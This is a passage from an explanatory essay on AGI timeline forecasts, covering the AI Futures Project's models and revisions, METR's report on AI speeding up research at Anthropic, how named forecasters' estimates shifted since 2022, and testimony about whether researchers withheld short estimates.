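Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. These figures imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives a date of May 2028. But he considered a present uplift as low as 1.04 just about possible, which would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April, which would move it to autumn 2027. Uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today therefore spreads the forecast over two and a half years.

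Kokotajlo also had to choose a doubling time. Staff surveys at Anthropic implied about two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, then settled on five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that growth was slower.

All the methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also had a rough check in the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had first measured real progress at about 65% of that pace and later raised this to 75%. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. However, the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but the AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously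 favored their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from a simplified version before setting his numbers for uplift.

The authors then adjust the output by hand. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that even this milestone, which is well short of superintelligence, comes after the start of 2035. Lifland had also chosen a later date than the *AI 2027* model gave him, 2030 instead of December 2028, and now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

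### The November update

Three months later the group moved its dates again. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

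The authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. For AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, they give a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. Their dates for the superhuman AI researcher depend on the method:

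| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
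| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least secure. The authors got it by running the model with many combinations of inputs and discarding every run that didn't match METR's finding. Fewer than one run in 25 had matched under any of their settings, so the date depends on combinations they had considered unlikely three months before. The mismatch could equally mean that the model has the wrong structure. They looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when they also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

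The newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* accepts that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It argues that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the date dramatically. It also suggests that forecasters who changed their minds in November had been slow to absorb what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported.

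Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's estimate that the pace is 2 times the historical one, and no change of method would fix that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders can rerun the forecast with any number in that range.

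## How estimates moved after 2022

The AI Futures Project publishes each change to its forecast dates, and these records show that the same few people moved them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Most evidence of changing opinion is less direct. The expert survey's median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus median has moved by decades since 2020, but neither tracks the same individuals over time. A median can move without anyone changing their mind if new participants expect AGI sooner than the old ones did.

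A few people have given dates often enough for a reader to track each person's estimates over time. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed his own record in a December 2023 blog post, *On being wrong about AI*. Estimates in the table are comparable only if they come from the same person and refer to the same milestone.

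| Person | Milestone | Date of statement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Superhuman AI | 2009 | Plausibly thousands of years |
| | | December 2023 | Withdraws the 2009 answer, gives no date |
| Legg | Human-level AI | 2011 | 50% by 2028 |
| | | October 2023 | 50% by 2028 |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020 | Median about 2050 |
| | | 2022 | Median 2040 |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people | Earlier view, recalled in 2023 | 30 to 50 years or more |
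| | | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years |
| | | November 2026 | Perhaps within 10 years |
| Bengio | Human-level AI | Earlier view, recalled in 2023 | Decades or even centuries |
| | | July 2023 | Possibly a few years, possibly decades |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Early 2025 | Median 2045 |
| | Full automation | November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | April 2025 | Median 2028 |
| | | January 2026 | Around 2030 |
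| | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| | | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Before November 2026 | Median about 2030 |
| | | November 2026 | Median 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | December 2025 | 5 to 10 years |
| | | May 2026 | About 2030 |
| | | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

The first rows for Hinton and Bengio are weaker evidence than the rest because they give each man's earlier view as he described it in 2023. Someone who has just changed his mind may exaggerate how much his view changed.

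### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Hinton announced his reversal in an interview with the New York Times in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. His main reason was that thousands of copies of one neural network can each learn something different and then share all of it, whereas people can pass on what they know only slowly, by talking and writing. He had spent much of his career assuming that making networks more like brains would make them better, but he now suspected that networks already had the better way to learn. Copies of a network could share what they learned long before 2023, but only the newest models were good enough for him to take the argument seriously.

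Bengio's reason had more to do with the speed of progress, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had mastered language much sooner than he expected. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but that researchers now thought it might be only years away.

Some people shortened their estimates before ChatGPT came out. In a recorded conversation in 2009, Aaronson told Eliezer Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years, and he repeated the figure when Yudkowsky expressed disbelief. Aaronson changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic", when he saw evidence that generative AI was about to take off, and he accepted what became a two-year position at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. A blog post discussed his change of mind in July 2022, almost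 five months before ChatGPT's release (New Savanna, 2022). Ajeya Cotra also moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 before the release.

Legg didn't change his estimate. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, because he expected computing power and data to both keep growing exponentially for decades. GPT-4 was roughly what that expectation implied, so it gave him little reason to revise his estimate.

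A median forecast moves later as years pass without AGI, so he could keep his at 2028 only if what he saw in those years was encouraging enough to offset that shift. A forecaster whose date stays the same may therefore have become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

### Later dates in 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, persuaded many people in AI that AGI was close. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that in the second half of the year forecasts moved back to dates even later than those given before reasoning models. He considered several explanations, including changes of mood, confusion and a series of unpredictable research results.

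Some people explained their updates at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4. If those arguments had been right, the best model might have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no large jump, even with GPT-5.

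He estimated that the horizon's doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, although METR has changed some of the tasks since he made his estimates. By this measure, AI progress sped up in 2025, yet many forecasters moved their dates later that year because they had expected it to speed up even more.

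Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June that AI still lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He thought change could still be fast once it began. If copies of an AI did different jobs across the economy and pooled what they learned, one system would be learning every job at once, and might quickly become a superintelligence without better algorithms. He expected some warning, because companies have a strong incentive to release new abilities early. A broken version of continual learning should therefore appear before one that works as well as a person's.

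Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his estimate later. He expected AGI in 2027 when he and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027*, and in 2028 by the time they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By the turn of the year he was saying around 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him explaining that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

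The estimates also moved partly because the AI Futures Project changed its mind about how AI development works, as well as about how fast it was going. In December 2025 it replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before AI could do all the coding by itself.

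The Independent also gave 2034 as the project's new date for superintelligence. That figure came from Lifland's settings, and the AI Futures Project lists the article among those with substantial errors. Articles in October 2026 repeated the January story and reported that Kokotajlo had moved to 2034. This wrongly suggested that his forecast was moving later. It was moving earlier, and he had already published a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

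Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group of forecasters who had overestimated that year's progress and concluded that, as a whole, they should not revise their AGI dates much. Its analysis also shows why the same result can affect two forecasters differently. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, so a low score counted against their view. But someone can expect AGI later because they think benchmarks measure progress towards it poorly. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, the company Ege Erdil helped to found. Someone who shares Mechanize's view can reasonably keep the same date even as AI passes more benchmarks.

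### The turn in 2026

Forecast dates began to move earlier again at the start of 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved earlier by about a year and a half, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They also noticed how quickly people were adopting the agents. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

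Hassabis's dates also moved earlier, though by less than they first appear to. Five to ten years from December 2025 is roughly 2030 to 2035, so his May answer of "about 2030" was still at the early end of his previous range. He may only have started quoting the part of the range that worried him most. His October answer of 2028 or 2029 is a clearer change because it is earlier than that whole range.

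The largest shift came after 5 November, when METR published its estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and his colleagues say the METR report influenced all of them more than anything else. They calculate that AI's speed-up of progress is now five months ahead of their original scenario. This reversed one of the main reasons they had pushed back their dates in December 2025, when they lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

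In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) also moved towards earlier dates, for two reasons. AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised, so full automation of that research was closer than he had thought. AI was also improving faster than he had expected, so the remaining progress would take less time. He treats the speed of progress after full automation as a separate question, which depends on whether AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips, and he made only a moderate update on it. Someone could therefore accept his earlier date and still expect a slower transition to superintelligence.

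In a 19 November article for Defense One headlined "I was seriously wrong", Croxton also says that AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Hinton also spoke publicly that month, but his own date changed less than some accounts suggest. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reproduces a social media post that claims Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, had convinced him that AI might outsmart people in 18 months. In the quoted remarks, Hinton says that he has been telling people it might happen within ten years, and that he finds it terrifying that Christiano's lectures put it as little as 18 months away. He does not say that he now accepts the shorter estimate. He was about to tell the leaders of the 27 European Union countries what Christiano had said, and they could easily have assumed that he shared Christiano's view.

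Christiano's warnings are mostly about danger and shouldn't be read as dates for AGI. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. A 5% risk can be meaningful, so the second statement is compatible with a median estimate several years away.

The November revisions were not fully independent, because most of these people were responding to a single report whose most important evidence they could not see. The AI Futures Project also used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Mother Jones points out that people who worry about such risks form a small community, and that Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano. These ties make the agreement weaker evidence, though they are no reason to suspect anyone's honesty.

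Some evidence weighed against such a large shift. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his summary of another METR finding, that AI still could not make the most important contributions to training models on its own. OpenAI then released more detailed data about its own work. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, using a measure similar to the one behind METR's headline figure. The two companies may differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. A forecaster who moved their date by three years because of the Anthropic figure alone should probably have moved it back a little after seeing OpenAI's.

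Others thought the revisions were late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), the newsletter writer thezvi was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, the document Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 5.5 model had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, whereas Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Company staff had been saying for months that what they saw inside pointed to early dates, and thezvi asks why anyone expected an outside team with access to the same information to react differently.

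### When the revisions keep going one way

A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, so a long series of moves towards earlier dates looks like a sign of bad reasoning. How bad it looks depends on how far the forecaster moved and where they started.

There is a limit on how often a good forecaster's estimate can rise a long way. Suppose someone is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. If they now give AGI by 2030 a probability *p*, the chance that their estimate will ever climb to a higher value *q* is at most

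*p* / *q*

If a hundred separate forecasts each start at 5%, about five of the events should happen. If twenty of those forecasts rose to 50% at some point, about ten of those twenty events should happen, which is twice the number expected at the start. So no more than ten of the hundred forecasts can reach 50%.

At most one in ten good forecasters who start at 5% will ever reach 50%, so a forecaster who made that move was either in that minority or started too low. The second explanation deserves serious consideration, but the first is also plausible. The Redwood Research forecaster's move from around 15% to just under 30% needs even less explanation, since a well-calibrated estimate can double as often as half the time.

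The number of times a forecaster revises an estimate in the same direction is a poor guide to whether the revisions are reasonable. If a forecaster expects a good result from a new AI model in most months, each good result should raise their probability of AGI by a given date only slightly, while a rare bad month should lower it a lot. Ten small increases in a row may therefore be reasonable.

Since 2025, Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions, later for most of a year and then earlier. This rules out a bias toward always moving them the same way, but he may still have been following the general mood about AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten finds it a little suspicious that earlier forecasts, including Cotra's, changed in the same direction as that mood, but concedes that they changed before ChatGPT's release, when the mood changed most. The suspicion is also hard to test, because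 a new model that impresses everyone should change both the mood and the forecasts. Kokotajlo's published inputs help, because readers can see that he shortened the doubling time after new measurements and judge whether the measurements justified it.

Of those whose estimates moved a long way, Aaronson gives the fullest explanation. He starts in his own defence by saying that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, foresaw how far neural networks would go simply by getting bigger. Yudkowsky correctly expected dramatic progress, but had seemed to expect it from a revolutionary discovery. Ray Kurzweil foresaw much of it, but he made so many other confident predictions, with such precise years, that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened.

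He nevertheless concludes that he made a mistake in how he handled his ignorance. He had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, even though those who assumed that things would stay much the same were also making a prediction. He summarises the lesson as never using "radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that little will change.

In 2009 he said that his uncertainty was in the exponent, which suggests that he was unsure even how many zeros the number of years had. As an invented example, suppose he had given equal chances to 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. That forecast gives a 25% chance of superhuman AI within ten years and 50% within a century. Anyone who took it seriously would have started preparing immediately. "It could be thousands of years" accurately described the long end of the forecast, but it sounded like a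 reason to ignore the chance that superhuman AI would arrive within ten years.

Readers of his post disagreed about whether he had made a mistake. One thought his reasoning had been good even though his conclusion was wrong, and that Yudkowsky had reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 the theory had seemed to rule out such progress with any method in the foreseeable future. He thought researchers had greatly overestimated how well they understood learning and how complicated the human brain was. If so, the reasoning was flawed, but nearly the whole field shared the flaw, and no forecaster could have fixed it by being more careful with probabilities.

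Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he found Kurzweil's reasoning weak but trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own because they had turned out better. He had never resolved this conflict, but was leaning further towards Kurzweil over time.

In December 2023, Mark Srednicki defended Aaronson's old position outright. He saw no sign that even human-level AI was close, and proposed testing whether an AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common prime numbers are, given only the elementary facts it needs. He added that ChatGPT had not even learned to multiply. Less than three years later, Mother Jones reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about prime numbers, made with Claude. Srednicki's test was somewhat different, since he wanted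 to see what an AI could do without modern tools, but it would be hard to argue now that AI is as far from serious mathematics as he thought.

Forecasters whose predicted dates have been too late several times may overcorrect. *Quickly, There's No Time* supports the move towards earlier dates but warns that some forecasters now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only one possibility. Once forecasters have fixed the cause of an error, past misses are no reason to move their dates any further. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress since early 2025, except AI company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for what those leaders predicted within six would have done well.

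### Changed minds and changed statements

A public forecast shows that a person was willing to give a date by then, but they may have reached the belief years earlier. If many researchers had privately expected AGI by 2030 before ChatGPT, and said so only once the prediction no longer sounded eccentric, their public dates would look much the same as if ChatGPT had changed their minds.

Hinton gave his new date as he was leaving Google, and said he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His explanation about copies of an AI model sharing what they learn suggests that his view really had changed. But the timing of his announcement depended partly on his resignation, so he may have changed his mind before May 2023.

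People can also stay silent because they doubt themselves. In 2014, it occurred to Aaronson that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should produce something far better than the chatbots of the day. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying it, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know. Anyone comparing his public statements from 2009 and 2023 would miss this hunch, although he had no wish to hide it.

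He could expect ridicule whether his estimate was too early or too late. When he began to take GPT-3 seriously, people told him confidently that it was no different from a simple 1960s chatbot. In 2023, others mocked him for having said "thousands of years". He says anyone who names a specific way the world might change radically will be mocked like this, even when everything needed for the change seems to be in place.

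His job at OpenAI is better evidence of what he believed than any date, because he gave up two years of other work for it. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, the direction of the changes suggests that their beliefs changed. In 2025, both moved their forecasts to later dates, even though this invited newspapers to report that their best-known prediction had failed. A forecaster who had always expected AGI early, and was only becoming more willing to admit it, would have given earlier and earlier dates.

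## Testimony that researchers hid short estimates or gave long ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish nearly everything they think about AGI dates, so others don't suspect them of hiding their estimates. The suspicion mostly concerns researchers who said less, especially between 2016 and the release of ChatGPT, and the evidence is what those researchers and their acquaintances have said since. "Hiding a short estimate" can mean several things, some much worse than others. An invented example is a researcher who privately gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060.

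| Conduct | What the researcher says in public | Best evidence that people have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping quiet | Nothing | First-hand |
| Giving a date without reasons | "About 2030" | First-hand |
| Stressing the late end of an honest range | "It might not come until 2060" | Inferred, and disputed |
| Stating a later date than they believe | "About 2050" | Suspicion only |

In this section, evidence is first-hand if people describe their own conduct and second-hand if they describe someone else's. It is inferred if readers have to deduce the conduct, for instance from a gap between two statements. A researcher who says "about 2050" while privately expecting an earlier date has said something false, but one who only keeps a short estimate private has not.

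### Keeping quiet

In December 2019, a commenter in the forum discussion that Riceissa started recalled a "hush" about timelines among people working on threats to humanity's survival. He said it began around the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, in early 2017. Since then, people had told him in lowered voices how worried they were, but had rarely explained why. He wrote that many well-informed people explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. He had in mind people at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

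He had heard this advice himself, so his account is good evidence that people gave it, but much weaker evidence about who followed it or what dates they would otherwise have published. He also guessed that much of the secrecy came from companies such as DeepMind, which made visitors sign confidentiality agreements and required staff to get permission for blog posts about AI. A company would be just as secretive if it were only protecting ordinary commercial information.

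Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, said in 2021 that someone had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. The person's reason was that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. This is the clearest first-hand statement that fear of speeding up AI stood in the way of an estimate. But her statement does not include the date she would have given, so the post might have argued that AGI was a long way off.

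Ajeya Cotra was similarly cautious about a late date. She asked readers of her 2020 draft, which put transformative AI around 2050, not to share it widely in abbreviated form. According to an AI-written summary that a forum commenter later quoted, she also mentioned a concern that a slick or official-looking report could increase interest in building more capable AI.

The account that best fits the suspicion concerns a private talk in 2018. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to correct his view that Open Philanthropy had put its money and reputation behind dates that were too late. One person replied on LessWrong that they remembered attending the talk. As the commenter remembered it, about two people hosted it, and Open Philanthropy worked closely with them or regarded them as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines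 seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in without convincing them that it was dangerous.

That is the motive people suspect, but the evidence is second-hand. The attendee told the story seven years later and kept a promise of confidentiality by naming nobody, so the hosts cannot confirm or correct it. "Taking short timelines seriously" is also vague, since it could mean expecting AGI within five years or giving it a one-in-ten chance within twenty. The second view was public, because Open Philanthropy had published a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, arguing that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The attendee infers that secrecy did a lot to shape what the funder believed and signalled, but the hosts did not say so.

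Memories from those years can be wrong. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* described exchanges with Yudkowsky and another MIRI employee from around 2016 to 2018. In January 2026, the commenter found the old messages. The commenter had misremembered important details, and added a note asking readers to treat the account as unreliable. Nobody can check the 2018 talk this way unless someone kept notes.

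Toby Ord did keep records. In 2017 he asked well-known staff at FHI, though not Bostrom, to draw curves showing their probability of AGI over time. Nobody saw anyone else's curve during the exercise. Replying to Yudkowsky on 22 December 2025, Ord gave the median dates of the eight curves:

2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

The middle of these dates is 2034, and Ord was one of the people who chose it. AI researchers surveyed the year before had given even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but an influential group clearly held private estimates much earlier than the best-known public estimate. Ord does not say that anyone agreed to keep the curves secret, and colleagues who do an exercise like this have no particular reason to publish it. The exercise is strong evidence of what the eight participants believed,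 but it provides almost no evidence about why the public did not hear of it for eight years.

The philosopher William MacAskill said that 2017 brought a "Great AI Timelines Scare". DeepMind's Go programs had already frightened people when a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing that AGI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in ten to twenty years. MacAskill now thinks the researchers who said five years were remarkably insightful about the importance of making models bigger, but much too early about the date. Keeping an estimate private does not make it more accurate, and anyone who learned of the five-year estimates in 2017 and trusted them would have expected AGI by 2022.

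In a forum exchange from before Cotra moved her median to 2040, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that people who expected AGI in under 15 years often did not say so publicly because they were worried about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. He held early dates himself and knew others who did, so he was well placed to notice, but his comment is second-hand evidence about those other people. He also mentioned that the wider public considered early dates crazier than late ones, so fear of ridicule, as well as fear of a race to build AGI, could also explain the silence.

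MIRI's 2018 decision not to publish its research by default covered research results, not forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In its update that year, MIRI said publicly that many of its staff considered short timelines at least plausible and that they disagreed with one another. In April 2017, it had already reported that senior staff thought an early date more likely than before, while still giving a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by, for example, 2035.

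Riceissa knew of these statements and thought they did not match reports from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related training organisation, had very short timelines. Those reports are hearsay, and even if they are accurate, the public statements were not necessarily false. "Medium-to-high probability" of no AGI by 2035 is vague enough that it could mean 40%, which would leave a 60% chance that AGI arrives by then.

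Some people did publish short estimates. In the same year as the confidential talk, Arnold (2018) posted *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* on LessWrong. He wrote that his estimate had changed over two years from between 25 and 100 years to one where ten years seemed plausible and thirty quite likely. He also summarised the views of Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, including that there might be only ten years left, and urged readers to consider rearranging their lives around such dates.

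Some of the people who stayed silent, or told others to, had reasons unrelated to a race. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky says he has long been yelling at people to stop trading their "stupid little timelines" as if they were star signs. If he was one of those at MIRI who advised against sharing dates, he may have thought the dates worthless. Another participant, an AI safety researcher, tries to ignore timelines because discussing them polarises people and wastes time. While working at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, he had asked someone from the funder what they believed on some question. They refused to say because they did not want the people they funded to adopt their views, which frustrated him, and he argued with them.

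Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was also reluctant to give probabilities before he published his 2075 median. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, he explains that a bare number encourages people to copy one another and form shallow alliances, and that it hides the more useful reasoning behind it. A researcher with this attitude might withhold a late estimate, such as 2075, as readily as an early one, such as 2030. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from silence alone, and it is a mistake to assume that everyone who has not published an estimate is concealing an early one.

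Rumours last longer when people will not talk. One participant in the 2019 discussion had half-believed the rumour about MIRI and Dario Amodei for about two years. He had heard it from people who attended the 2017 conference, never from anyone at MIRI, and saw little evidence against it until people discussed it publicly. Other second-hand stories about what people privately believed may have survived only because nobody could contradict them.

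### Dates without reasons

Some people would give a date but not defend it. The best evidence is that Kokotajlo openly withheld private information in December 2025. In the earlier exchange, he had written that people who voiced early dates were deliberately evasive about their arguments, again because they feared the arguments could do harm.

Kokotajlo said that the people whose views he respected had median forecasts of two to forty years, and that anyone who said fifty or more was "pretty silly". His opponent in the argument complained that this position had almost no solid public defences and, as far as he knew, hardly any private ones. As an outsider, the opponent could not tell whether the arguments were secret, weak or just unwritten.

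In a 2021 discussion of Taylor's statement, one participant explained how reluctance to give reasons can lead someone to say nothing at all. To fill in the example, suppose a researcher expects AGI by 2030 because she thinks two known techniques would produce it if somebody combined them. Saying "2030" wouldn't reveal the techniques, but people would ask why, and she would have to either describe the combination or refuse to answer, so she may find it easier never to mention the date.

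Another participant gave a small example that involved an idea rather than a forecast. Around 2014 he thought that methods for changing the style of images might also work on music, if a program treated a song as a picture of its frequencies. He did not post the idea, and the first similar paper he knows of came out in 2018. He was unsure whether posting it would have made any difference. People who withhold a technical idea for this reason may also withhold a forecast that depends on it, which they can do without misleading anyone about the date.

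### Stressing the late end

A forecaster with an honest but wide range can choose which part to emphasise. This is part of Yudkowsky's complaint about Open Philanthropy, which acknowledged that AGI might arrive early. He does not think the acknowledgement excuses it. He asks readers to imagine a ship that has hit an iceberg, where a few passengers are beginning to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit then stands up and says that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week. Although he has mentioned the danger, the passengers are likely to sit down again.

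Karnofsky, by contrast, used his 10% estimate to argue for urgency. He wrote in 2016 that believing the chance was more than 10% by 2036 was important to giving AI risk such a high priority. In his reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, he says that a 10 to 50% chance seemed like plenty to justify urgent action, and a bold bet compared with what most people assumed. While overseeing the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what it should do if only ten, five or even three years remained.

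A forecast of "10% by 2036" is alarming to someone who had never expected AGI this century, but it may sound complacent to someone at MIRI. Nobody in the discussion reports choosing the figure to calm potential competitors. The charge that the funder stressed the late end is inferred from how its publications came across, and the 2016 essay counts against it.

In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a broader accusation against effective altruists, a movement that included much of the funder's staff. He thought they had been too strategic in presenting their views and had played down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist. Scott Alexander replied that he had not seen them being particularly shy, and quoted grave public warnings from both Karnofsky and Amodei. Another participant, who knew many people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, said he had never felt any pressure from them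 to play down his concerns, but agreed that some effective altruists equivocated.

One person in that argument had a strong impression that Cotra had once encouraged this sort of restraint, but was only about 75% confident that she had done so in writing. Another remembered no such thing, and a search with chatbots found no clear quotation. The argument was mainly about how openly people spoke of the danger from AI. Someone could play down the danger and still give an honest date, so even a confirmed example would not show that anybody had distorted a forecast.

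### A later date than one believes

No researcher in these accounts admits to publicly giving a later AGI date than they believed in order to avoid speeding up a race, and no one identifies another person who did. Deliberate overstatement is at present a suspicion without a documented case, though an admission could exist in a book or an interview.

The closest thing to an admission, though with a different motive, comes from a commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought. He says that his stated probabilities may differ slightly from his full view, which takes account of what other people think. He usually gives numbers closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, so that people don't copy opinions that were themselves copied. He does not say whether this makes his dates earlier or later.

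Even this kind of adjustment could make public and private dates differ noticeably. Kokotajlo once asked readers of a post for two forecasts, one based only on their own understanding and one that also took other people's views into account. The first kind were notably earlier. A researcher might therefore tell a friend "2030" because her own arguments lead there, write "2040" in public to allow for the many experts who disagree, and sincerely mean both. A friend who heard only "2030" could easily conclude that she was hiding her real opinion in public.

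The lack of admissions is some evidence against overstatement, though not much. As an invented example, suppose an onlooker gives even odds that some researchers overstated their dates, and thinks that if they did, there is a 60% chance that at least one would have admitted it publicly by now. With no admission, the probability that it happened falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%.

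If the onlooker thinks an admission would be only 20% likely, because it would damage the researcher's reputation, the probability falls only to 44%.

Open Philanthropy is the best place to look for a mismatch between published and private dates, because several people have described what its staff believed when it was publishing late dates. Karnofsky says that a post he published in 2021 is probably the best description of his views then and, broadly, for several years before. In it he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. By December 2025 he put the 50% point at about 2031. This is first-hand testimony that his public and private dates matched, although someone who had misstated his views would have reason to say the same.

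Other people's recollections are mixed. The researcher who had argued with the funder about its refusal to share its beliefs had some knowledge of its internal views, and agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarized them for 2020. Another commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says that many staff expected AI sooner. MacAskill's impression was that people around the funder generally expected AI earlier than Cotra's report forecast.

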